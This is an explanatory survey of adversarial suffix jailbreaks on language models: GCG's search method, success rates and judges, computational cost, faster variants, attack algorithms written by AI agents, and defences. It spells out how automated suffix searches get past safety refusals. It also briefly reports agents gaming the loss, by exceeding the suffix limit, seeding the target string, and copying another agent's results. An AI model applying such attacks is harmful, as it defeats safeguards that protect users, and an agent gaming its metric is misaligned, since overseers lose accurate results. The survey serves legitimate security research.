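# Adversarial suffix attacks on language models: cost, detection, transfer between models, and images and audio

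## What an adversarial suffix is and how it is found

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text that makes a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker adds it to the end of the unchanged request. A program finds the string by trying a very large number of small changes and keeping those that make a compliant reply more probable. The result is usually a jumble of word pieces, punctuation and bits of code. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search algorithm that most later researchers use or compare their own with. Before GCG, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's refusals) came mostly from people who wrote scenarios by hand to mislead the model. Automated searches for such prompts existed, but they rarely worked on models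 with safety training.

### Tokens, refusals and access

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama-2 models, released in 2023, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it. So anyone who can run the model can calculate how probable a particular reply is without having the model generate it.

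Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable, and then train it further to act as an assistant. This later training usually uses ratings of the model's replies by people or other models, and it includes safety training, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". After a harmful request, the opening words of a refusal become very likely, and the opening words of a helpful answer become very unlikely but still possible. A suffix search looks for text that makes those helpful opening words more likely when it is added to the request.

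How an attacker can search for a suffix depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each number that enters a calculation, the rate at which the result would change if that number changed slightly. A suffix attack uses gradients to adjust the input instead of the weights, which are what training adjusts. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's replies, like an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot.

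GCG needs white-box access, which anyone has to a model with published weights. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that someone with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing instead of searching for a suffix. White-box attacks are still worth studying because they test how deep safety training goes, and because a suffix found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one.

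### What the search tries to achieve

The search needs a number to push down, and GCG uses the negative logarithm of the probability of a target response, the opening words of a compliant answer:

loss = −log p(target response | request + suffix)

If the target had two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, its probability would be 0.05 and the loss about 3.0. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to begin its reply with the target.

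For a request to write a poem about rain, the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain", without the poem itself. Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not targeting a complete answer. A request has many acceptable answers, and the model might hardly ever give the one the attacker writes down. A full answer also fits only one request, whereas an attacker would like a suffix that works on many. The attacker hopes that a model that has begun by agreeing will go on to answer the request, because a refusal is unlikely to follow "Sure, here is".

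The target also has to repeat the request. If the search aimed only for the word "Sure", it could succeed with a suffix that told the model to ignore the request and tell a joke, because the model could say "Sure" and then tell the joke.

### One step of the search

Jain and colleagues contrast text with images, where this kind of attack is much older. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount in the direction given by the gradient. Text can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing between one token and another. A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single-token changes, and testing each one takes a separate run of the model. GCG therefore uses the gradient to choose which changes to test.

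1. The program computes the gradient of the loss at each suffix position. To do so it represents the token there as a list of zeros, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a single one marking the token in place. The gradient then holds one number per vocabulary token, a rough forecast of what the loss would do if that token moved in.
2. At each position it keeps the k tokens with the most negative values, which are the most promising replacements.
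3. It builds a batch of B candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one change: a random position, and a random token from that position's list of k.
4. It runs the model on every candidate and computes the exact loss.
5. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step starts from there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned to refuse requests for poems. The request is "Write a poem about rain", the suffix has three tokens, and the search starts from three exclamation marks with a loss of 9.0. With k = 2, the program uses the gradient to pick two candidate tokens for each position: "lamp" and "seven" for the first, "kindly" and "roof" for the second, and "begin" and "blue" for the third. This gives six possible changes, and with B = 4 the program draws four of them.

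| Candidate suffix | Loss the gradient forecasts | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| lamp ! ! | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| ! roof ! | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| ! ! begin | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| ! ! blue | 8.1 | 8.8 |

"lamp" has the best gradient score, but it raises the loss. Such errors are common because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one. "! ! begin" has the lowest exact loss, 7.2, so the program keeps it. The probability of the target has risen about sixfold, from roughly 1 in 8,100 to 1 in 1,300. The program then computes new gradients for "! ! begin" and repeats the process. At a loss of 0.1, the model would open with the target about nine times in ten.

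The search is greedy because it takes the best candidate from each batch and never goes back. In Zou and colleagues' algorithm, it takes that candidate even if the current suffix was better, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. The search is also random, so two runs on the same request will usually end in different strings.

### What came before, and one suffix for many requests

Most of this method existed by 2020. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) aimed to find out what language models had learned, not to attack them. The researchers added a few "trigger" tokens to film reviews and searched for the triggers that best led a model to fill a blank with a positive or negative word. The best trigger for one model was five grammatically unconnected words, including "atmosphere" and "dialogue". With it, the model classified 91% of test reviews correctly, compared with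 85% for a prompt the researchers wrote themselves. The search already used gradients to propose k tokens and then checked each by running the model.

AutoPrompt, however, picks one position before each step and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. If the invented search above had picked only the first position, it would have tested "lamp" and "seven" and never found "begin". Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor, but it accounts for much of GCG's advantage in their results.

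They also compared GCG with two methods, PEZ and GBDA, that treat the suffix as a set of continuous quantities. This makes optimisation easy, and the attack would be almost trivial if it could use those quantities directly. But an attacker cannot type them into a chat window, so both methods have to convert the result into real tokens, and neither achieved much after the conversion.

A universal suffix is one string that works on many different requests to the same model. To find one, GCG adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own target response, and looks for replacements that lower the sum. It scales each request's gradient to the same length before adding them, so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all those already included. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than starting with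 the whole set.

Gradients can also be added across models, provided the models divide text into tokens in the same way. Otherwise, the entries of their gradients would refer to different tokens. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two to four open models at once. Some of these suffixes also worked on commercial systems whose weights they could not see, though the success rates were very uneven.

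### The white-box results of 2023

For their tests, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. An attack succeeds on a string if the model outputs that exact text, and on a behaviour if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. A language model without safety training wrote most of the entries from a handful of examples. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 near-identical requests among the 520 in the published file. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that ten minutes with a search engine was enough to answer half of a sample of 20 AdvBench requests. AdvBench has nevertheless remained the usual test set, often in a version of 50 requests without the duplicates.

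The 2023 experiments used suffixes of 20 tokens, k = 256, a batch of 512 and 500 steps. With these settings, each step tests at most a tenth of the 5,120 listed changes, and a full run evaluates about 256,000 candidates. The targets were Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had extensive safety training, and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives success rates in per cent.

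| Task | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, GCG | Llama-2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings, one search each | 88 | 25 | 57 | 3 |
| Behaviours, one search each | 99 | 95 | 56 | 45 |
| Universal suffix, the 25 behaviours used in the search | 100 | 96 | 88 | 36 |
| Universal suffix, 100 held-out behaviours | 98 | 98 | 84 | 35 |

The success rate to quote for a universal suffix on Llama-2 is 84%, measured on behaviours not used in the search. Later papers often give 88%, which is the rate on the behaviours used in the search (22 out of 25). The mistake is easy to make because the original paper's overview reports 88% without saying which set it comes from. The rate for exact strings on Vicuna is also 88%, which adds to the confusion.

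Vicuna was an easy target. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent it 50 AdvBench requests with no attack, it gave harmful answers to about a quarter of them. The Llama-2 results are therefore a better test of the method. Surprisingly, a single suffix for all behaviours did better on Llama-2 than a separate search for each one, 84% against 56%. One possible reason is that a search on one request can lower the loss by fitting the exact words of one target, whereas a suffix that has to work on 25 requests must reduce the model's tendency to refuse more generally. The 84% also comes from a single suffix, and another run might have produced a better or worse one.

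Newer models vary just as widely. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five open models of about seven billion parameters and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply was harmful. GCG succeeded on 94% of requests to Mistral, 91% to Vicuna, 45% to Qwen2.5, 40% to Llama-2 and 11% to DeepSeek's chat model. They also ran separate searches that optimized the tokens in front of the request instead of after it. These prefixes succeeded more often than the suffixes on Qwen2.5, at 60%, and less often on Mistral, at 71%. Putting the tokens at the end of the prompt is evidently a convention of the method and not always the best choice.

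### Who decides that an attack worked

All these percentages are attack success rates, the share of test requests for which the attack produces a reply judged harmful. The judge may be a rule, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the rate more than the choice of attack.

The oldest kind of judge checks a reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if none appear. One such judge, in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), uses 30 phrases and also requires a reply of at least ten characters. It takes almost no compute, always gives the same verdict on the same reply, and can sort about 215,000 replies at once. But it counts nonsense and unusually worded refusals as successes, and it counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

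*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested the refusal-phrase rule from the GCG work on 300 exchanges. Three experts had labelled a set of exchanges, and the researchers added 100 that began with innocent questions. The rule agreed with the labels 56% of the time and counted 64% of the harmless replies as successful attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the rule miscounted only 23% of harmless replies in a smaller test of 100 exchanges. Much of the difference probably comes from the innocent questions in the larger set, because an ordinary answer to one contains no refusal and the rule therefore counts it as a jailbreak.

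Mazeika and colleagues instead fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on labelled replies to act as a classifier. It counts any clear attempt at the harmful behaviour as a success, even an incompetent one such as code that does not run, because they wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure whether the attacker gets anything useful, so they used a language model with a written rubric as the judge. It gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the reply is. They found that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so a good many "successes" are worthless to the attacker. The two judges disagree partly because they measure different things, both of which are valid.

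Recent jailbreak judges are fairly similar in accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on 400 replies that people had labelled, some from GCG attacks. The best, JADES, matched the labels 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the StrongREJECT rubric and 88% for the HarmBench classifier. JADES splits each request into sub-questions and scores them separately. The JADES team also made that set of replies, which might have favoured their judge, but it also came first on a second set from another group.

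The next table shows how GCG's own results vary with the judge, again in per cent. The first three rows come from Nguyen and colleagues, who used 50 requests and 250 steps. The others come from *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34 | 4 | 18 |
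| Vicuna-7B | 90 | 36 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3 | – | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7 | – | 39.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | – | 4.0 |

Checking responses for refusal phrases gives the highest attack success rate wherever it is compared with another method. The check is unreliable on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning seldom contains a stock refusal. Tan and colleagues interpret the low success rate for that model as evidence that larger models resist GCG better. That is hard to conclude from three models by three developers, especially as their searches tested 100 candidates a step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the original effort. Mazeika and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a family.

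The choice of judge can also make an attack seem to improve when it hasn't. When Tan and colleagues tried a less greedy version of GCG on Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by refusal phrases, but stayed about the same when GPT-4o was the judge.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic behind such distortions. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

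measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

If an attack actually works on 20% of requests and the error rates from JailbreakBench carry over, the refusal-phrase rule would give a success rate of about 70%, because it catches 91% of real successes but also counts 64% of failures as successes. The best judge in that comparison, a Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters, would give about 28%. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the error rates may themselves depend on the attack. Nonsense suffixes may produce rambling replies more often than fluent prompts do, and some judges misclassify rambling as compliance.

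An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize an earlier comparison in which GCG reached 31% on a larger Llama-2 model and a rival method reached 89%. GCG was scored on one reply per request, and the rival on the best of 392. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 of them would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect without an attack. They sent Llama-2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unaltered, and the language-model judge found a harmful reply for half of the requests. GCG, with one reply per request, had reached 18%.

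Published success rates for separate GCG searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat range from 56% in the original paper to 3% (Chao and colleagues), with 40% (Eddoubi and colleagues) and 32% (Mazeika and colleagues) in between. The studies used different judges, requests and reply lengths. Mazeika and colleagues showed that reply length alone can change a refusal-phrase score by up to 30%. A GCG success rate therefore means little without the judge and settings used. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and Vicuna was easier to attack than Llama-2 in every such comparison.

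Four questions about the method remain unsettled. How much computation does a search need, and how many queries does it need if the attacker cannot see the model's weights? How easily can a defender recognise a suffix, since most look strange? When does a suffix found on one model work on another? Does the same kind of search work on images and audio, where the attacker can change the input in small steps?

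## How much computation a search takes

A standard GCG search tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, so it runs the model 256,000 times to find one suffix. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, the parameters being its weights. Suppose the chat formatting, request, suffix and target response come to 100 tokens. One run of a model with 7 billion parameters then takes

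2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² operations

and the whole search takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷.

Nearly all of the computation goes into testing candidates. To get the gradient, the program runs the model forward once and then works backward from the loss to the input. The backward part takes about twice as much computation as a forward run. A step therefore takes about as much computation as 515 forward runs, 512 for the candidates and 3 for the gradient. By this count, testing candidates makes up more than 99% of the total, and Zou and colleagues call it "by far the dominant computation".

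Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. Each step took 9.2 seconds and 202 trillion operations on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, 500 steps take 77 minutes and about 10¹⁷ operations, less than a third of the estimate above. Their count may be lower because their prompts were shorter than 100 tokens, or because their program counted a multiplication and the following addition as one operation.

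The computation grows in proportion to the size of the model, so the same search on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Searching for a universal suffix can take up to 25 times as much computation with 25 requests, because the program has to run each candidate with every request.

### Testing fewer candidates

Testing candidates takes up nearly all the computation, so the obvious way to reduce it is to test fewer of them on the full model. Zhao and colleagues do this with a method called probe sampling, which uses a much smaller "draft" model to filter the candidates. In their main experiments the draft model was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as Llama-2-7B.

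1. The program computes the loss of all 512 candidates on the draft model.
2. It also tests 32 of them, chosen at random, on the full model. It compares how the two models rank these 32 and computes an agreement score between 0 and 1.
3. It keeps the candidates that did best on the draft model. The number it keeps is (1 − agreement) × 512 / 8, so it keeps fewer when the two models agree.
4. It tests those on the full model and picks the best candidate that the full model has seen.

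The agreement score averaged 0.45 with GPT-2, so the program kept about 35 candidates, and the full model tested about 67 per step instead of 512. On Llama-2, this cut a step from 202 to 41 trillion operations and from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, making it 3.5 times faster. Simulated annealing, which lets a search occasionally accept a worse suffix, cut the time to 2.7 seconds on its own. Using both methods cut it to 1.6 seconds, 5.6 times faster than plain GCG.

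The search that used less computation also succeeded more often, on 81% of requests instead of 69%, judged by the absence of refusal phrases. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps a greedy search. That may well be right, and the draft model may add little else. Under the agreement formula they print, two unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on average. If the program used that formula, GPT-2's score of 0.45 means that it was no better than chance at predicting which candidates Llama-2 would favour, and the search used less computation only because it tested fewer of them. The other draft models they tried fit this reading. The one that agreed best with Llama-2 gave the lowest success rate, 57%, and the one that agreed least gave the highest, 91%. This is partly because the program keeps fewer candidates when the score is high.

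Soft-GCG, described in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026), tests no candidates. It stores a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary for each position in the suffix, feeds the model a weighted mixture of tokens, and uses the gradient to adjust the probabilities smoothly. It also gradually lowers a "temperature", which pushes each mixture towards a single token, so that little changes when real tokens finally replace the mixtures. Each step needs one forward and one backward run, about as much work as 3 forward runs instead of 515. A search took 2.5 minutes, 33 times faster than the 81 minutes GCG took on the same hardware.

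GBDA, which uses the same mathematical technique as Soft-GCG, failed almost completely on Llama-2 in the 2023 tests. Soft-GCG matched or beat GCG on that model, possibly because of its gradual cooling. But in their long runs the researchers generated only one suffix per configuration, and they judged replies by checking for refusal phrases, so the speed-up is better established than the success rate.

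### Predicting the gradient

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) instead reduce the computation needed for the gradient. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. The researchers ran GCG on 80 requests and recorded the activations at one layer together with the true gradients. Adding copies with one token changed at random gave them 16,640 examples. They used these to fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the activations, which makes the backward run unnecessary. The attack uses the predicted gradient only to propose tokens, and still tests the candidates by running the model.

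Replacing exact gradients with predicted ones hardly changed the attack's success rate on HarmBench requests. It went from 17% to 19% for Llama-2 and from 49% to 51% for Qwen2.5-3B. With predicted gradients, the attack processed 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second.

A standard run could not gain that much, because the gradient accounts for less than 1% of its operations. Ciosek and colleagues ran only 25 steps per request, and a step on Llama-2 took well under a second, compared with 9.2 seconds for Zhao and colleagues on the same type of chip. Ciosek's group probably tested far fewer candidates per step, which would make the gradient a larger share of the computation. The formula must also be refitted for each model and kind of prompt. In a related attack that alters the model's numerical input directly, fitting took about three to four minutes and saved time overall only after 1,280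 to 2,113 attacks. Predicted gradients are therefore useful mainly to someone who needs thousands of quick, weak attacks rather than one strong suffix.

### Bigger steps and better starting points

A search can also save computation by taking fewer steps. GCG changes one token per step and usually starts from a row of exclamation marks. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) presents I-GCG, which can replace several tokens in one step by merging the changes from several of the best candidates in the tested batch. I-GCG also starts searches on hard requests from a suffix that already works on an easy one. *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* (2024) credits these two changes with making the search converge faster.

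*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) introduced MAGIC, another method that changes several tokens at once. MAGIC needed about a third fewer steps than GCG and succeeded on 74% of requests, compared with GCG's 54%.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* that the first token of the target response causes most of the delay in the search. Once a model has written "Sure", the rest of the target is much easier to get, but GCG gives every target token equal weight. Their method, DeGCG, first searches for a suffix that makes the model say "Sure", then starts a search on the full target from that suffix. The second search can correct a suffix that produces "Sure" but makes the model ignore the request.

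When each method ran for 500 steps in total, DeGCG raised the success rate of a universal suffix on Llama-2 from plain GCG's 21.7% to 43.9% on the requests used in the search, and from 19.5% to 39.0% on held-out requests. The HarmBench classifier judged success, so lenient scoring doesn't explain these results. Liu and colleagues also started the search on Llama-2 from a suffix found on Mistral, which gave 28.9% success on held-out requests. On three models that plain GCG already attacked with 69% to 84% success, DeGCG's gains were smaller and less consistent.

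### Aiming at the model's activations

Cakar and colleagues also tried replacing the target response. They used the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and its average activations on harmless ones. Earlier researchers had found that when they removed this direction from a model's activations, the model mostly stopped refusing. A suffix that keeps the activations away from the refusal direction might therefore have the same effect. In the version that worked best by refusal phrases, the loss was

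loss = average over all layers and tokens of (size of the activation along the refusal direction)²

After 200 steps on Llama-2, the suffix found with the new loss got past the refusal-phrase check on 91% of held-out requests, compared with 76% for GCG. But the HarmBench classifier counted only 1% of the replies as harmful with the new loss and none with GCG. Even with no suffix, the refusal-phrase check counted 39% of the replies as harmful, while the classifier counted none. The new loss apparently changed how the model worded its replies without making it comply. Removing the refusal direction inside the model raised the classifier's count to 62%, so the direction does matter, but a 200-step suffix search didn't suppress it enough.

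### Many short runs instead of one long one

Because GCG never backtracks, one poor early step can spoil the rest of a long run. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide the same 500 steps differently in *Breadth Beats Depth*. Their method, BOSS, makes ten separate runs of 30 steps, picks the four most promising suffixes and continues each for 50 more steps. It then chooses the best of the 14 resulting suffixes.

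BOSS also changes how the program chooses between candidate suffixes. A universal search normally compares them by their average loss over all its requests, but this can mislead because a request's loss can keep falling long after the model has started to comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies whenever the loss is below 1. A suffix with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.5 on four requests has a lower average (0.7) than a suffix with 0.8 on all four, but it works on only three requests, while the other works on all four. BOSS therefore first counts how many requests have a loss below a set threshold. It then ranks the suffixes that do well on this count by a mixture of the average loss and the loss on the hardest requests.

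Xiao and colleagues searched for universal suffixes on Llama-2 with 20 requests, then tested them on 200 requests, using the HarmBench classifier to judge the replies. Adding BOSS raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three repetitions, and the suffixes also worked better on most other models. I-GCG's success rate rose from 29.8% to 66.8%. Without BOSS, I-GCG did worse than plain GCG, which it was meant to improve.

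The paper's tests suggest that the selection rule matters at least as much as the breadth of the search, the explanation given in its title. When the researchers kept the short runs but chose the final suffix by average loss alone, GCG reached only 55.0%, and about two-thirds of the gain disappeared. This part of the gain takes almost no extra computation, because choosing a suffix takes far less than searching for one.

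### The same methods with equal computation

Each of these papers compares a new method with GCG, usually run with its 2023 settings. The comparison can favour the new method if its developers tuned it more carefully than GCG, or if its steps take more computation. *Claudini* (2026) avoids the second problem by giving 33 published methods the same number of operations, 10¹⁷ per search. At about 25 tokens per run, that allows up to 285,000 forward runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, close to the number in a standard search.

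The task was to make a model output ten random tokens using a 15-token suffix. Random strings have no meaning to exploit, so the test measures only how well the method searches. The researchers removed most of the parts of the methods designed to get around refusals. They also automatically tuned the settings of 25 methods, with 100 trials each on Qwen2.5-7B, and reran the best of these on new targets.

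The table shows the average loss over five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Lower is better, and reducing the loss by 1 makes the target at least 2.7 times as probable.

| Method | Usual settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, merged token changes | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| I-GCG, rescaled gradients | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC, averages gradients over recent steps | 3.85 | 2.74 |
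| Probe sampling | 4.10 | – |
| MAGIC | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| DeGCG | 5.33 | 5.37 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | – |

Two methods from 2024 share the name I-GCG. *Claudini* lists the one described above, which merges token changes, as MC-GCG. The 3.43 it reports for "I-GCG" is for the other method, by Qizhang Li and colleagues, which alters the gradient as it passes back through the model's layers.

Tuning alone lowered GCG's loss from 4.43 to 3.26, and no other method did noticeably better on its usual settings. I-GCG's merged changes beat GCG by 0.55 before tuning but by only 0.06 after. That gap is too small to be meaningful, since losses on a single model typically varied by 1 or 2 between targets. MAGIC, which its developers had found both faster and more successful than GCG, did worse than GCG with and without tuning. Probe sampling did only slightly better, even though it tests far fewer candidates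 per step and can therefore run many more steps.

Some of the progress is real, though. After tuning, the method with rescaled gradients still beat GCG by 0.75, and MAC beat it by 0.52. The test is also unfair to DeGCG, whose advantage comes from concentrating on the token that determines whether the model refuses or complies, because a random string has no such token. Liu and colleagues found that DeGCG doubled success on Llama-2, which is stronger evidence for the method than its poor loss here is against it.

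### Search algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* mainly tested whether AI agents could write better search algorithms than people had. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of the 33 methods and access to a computing cluster. The agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed budget, checked the loss and started again, mostly without human help. It did this 100 times with random targets, first on Qwen2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and finally on Gemma-7B.

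By its sixth attempt, the agent had beaten the best result from automatic tuning. Its two best algorithms reached an average loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method written by people. The improvement varied widely between models. One of the two had a loss of 0.27 on Qwen2.5-7B, where tuned GCG had 5.32. On Llama-2, the same algorithm had a loss of 4.49, worse than GCG with its usual settings (4.15) and much worse than tuned GCG (3.05).

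The agent reached this result mainly by combining existing ideas. Its most successful line of algorithms started from ADC, a 2024 method that, like Soft-GCG, adjusts mixtures of tokens and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. The agent added the rescaled gradients from Li and colleagues' I-GCG, and later changed how ADC adds up the losses of several parallel searches. It then tried 46 sets of settings for the resulting algorithm. Its few new ideas mostly dealt with stalled searches, for example by replacing some tokens at random after a set number of steps without improvement.

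The agents did worse in two tests that gave them only GCG and an internet connection. Claude's best loss on the Qwen targets used for development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 earlier methods. For GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, the losses were 6.03 and 1.06. In the GCG-only tests, Claude found probe sampling online and downloaded a small Qwen model as the draft model, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

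The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. In one long run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, tried many random seeds and started new searches from the best suffix so far. These changes lowered the loss on the request it was working with but did not help on others. GPT-5.5 put the target string into the starting suffix within eight attempts. In another run, it looked up the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same machines and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped it and went back to an earlier point.

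The new algorithms also worked on realistic tasks. The best one succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests against a guard model, which classifies requests as safe or unsafe, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. The agent developed that algorithm in a run on the guard model itself. The other test was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model has to process. An algorithm that the agent had developed only on random strings and smaller models succeeded in all 50 tests against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best tuned method written by people.

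### Why a low loss is not a success

Most of these comparisons use the loss because it is exact and takes little computation. For a single task, it is a fair guide to how often an attack succeeds. In the 2023 test with exact strings on Llama-2, GCG had an average loss of 0.3 and a success rate of 57%, while AutoPrompt had an average loss of 0.9 and a success rate of 3%. But a low loss does not guarantee the harmful answer that the attacker wants.

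Two suffixes can have the same loss but very different effects. In an invented example, both give a ten-token target a total loss of 3. With the first suffix, all of the loss comes from the opening word "Sure", which has a probability of 5%, so the model will almost always refuse. With the second, each of the ten tokens contributes 0.3 and has a probability of 74%, so the model will write the whole target if the software always picks the most probable token. DeGCG's results suggest that searches on Llama-2 often get stuck in the first situation.

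The target is also only the opening of an answer, so the loss doesn't change if the model writes "Sure, here is" and then refuses, gives a harmless answer or produces nonsense. A longer search can even make a suffix less effective on other models. When Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on models not used in the search, success rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss was still decreasing.

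### Larger models

Larger models take more computation to attack because every operation count scales with the number of parameters. It is less clear whether they are also harder to attack with the same number of steps. Tan and colleagues found that success rates on AdvBench fell from the smallest of their three models to the largest. They attribute this to the loss of a larger model varying in a more complicated way, which makes good suffixes harder to find. On a second set of requests, for harmful computer code, the success rates were 66.1% at half a billion parameters, 63.4% at 1 billion and 12.3% at 20 billion. Because the two smaller models were nearly equal on this set, the difference between them on AdvBench may have more to do with their safety training than with their size.

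Cakar and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they used one family of models, Google's Gemma 3. With 500 steps of Soft-GCG, the success rate fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion, even though each step used more computation on the larger models. The smallest version, with 270 million parameters, scored 100%, but its replies had become incoherent and the judge checked only for refusal phrases.

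Other results suggest that size does not protect a model. Mazeika and colleagues found that it made no difference within a model family. In the prompt-injection tests of *Claudini*, Claude's best algorithm succeeded 84% of the time on a model with 8 billion parameters and 100% of the time on one with 70 billion, for which the researchers allowed ten times as many operations. At least in that case, an attacker with enough computation for the larger model gained nothing by choosing the smaller one. The fall within Gemma 3 is the best evidence that size protects a model, but it comes from one short attack and may not hold for a stronger one.

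### What defenders gain from cheap attacks

Developers also need these attacks, mainly to test their own models. *Claudini* argues that a new defence should at least withstand attacks that an AI agent has adapted to it. Tuning alone has improved GCG so much that withstanding it at its 2023 settings is weak evidence that a defence works.

Developers also use attacks in adversarial training, where they attack a model during training and teach it to respond correctly anyway. They have to keep generating new suffixes, because a suffix that worked before an update may not work after it. Standard GCG is far too slow for this. At 77 minutes per suffix, generating one for each of 10,000 training examples would take an A100 almost a year and a half.

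A defender who controls the model can attack it by changing its activations directly, whereas an attacker with only a chat window has to produce text. Attacks on activations need only a few gradient steps, but they still account for much of the computation in training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied this for language models that classify text, such as content filters, and found that an eight-step attack took about two-thirds of all the computation. They computed the attacks on a smaller copy of the model, without a quarter of the units in one part of each layer, and then applied them to the full model. This cut the operations per training step by about 20%. Training only a tiny fraction of the parameters as well raised the saving to 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.

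Adversarial training can increase the computation needed to find a suffix without making the search impossible. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied models trained never to write the word "purple", a harmless stand-in for dangerous content. After adversarial training, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a starting point written by hand, but it could still find suffixes that worked. The study's searches took an average of 12 hours each on one A100.

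## How many queries an attack needs when the weights are hidden

The searches described so far ran on the attacker's own copy of a model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their main models, so an attacker has to send requests, called queries, to the company's servers and work from the responses.

Papers often count queries and computation together. For example, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) write in *PAL* that GCG requires up to 256,000 queries, but those are runs of a model on the attacker's own machine, which take computing time and are visible to nobody else. A company that hosts a model charges for each query, can record it and can close the account that sent it. At January 2024 prices, 256,000 queries to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost $18.

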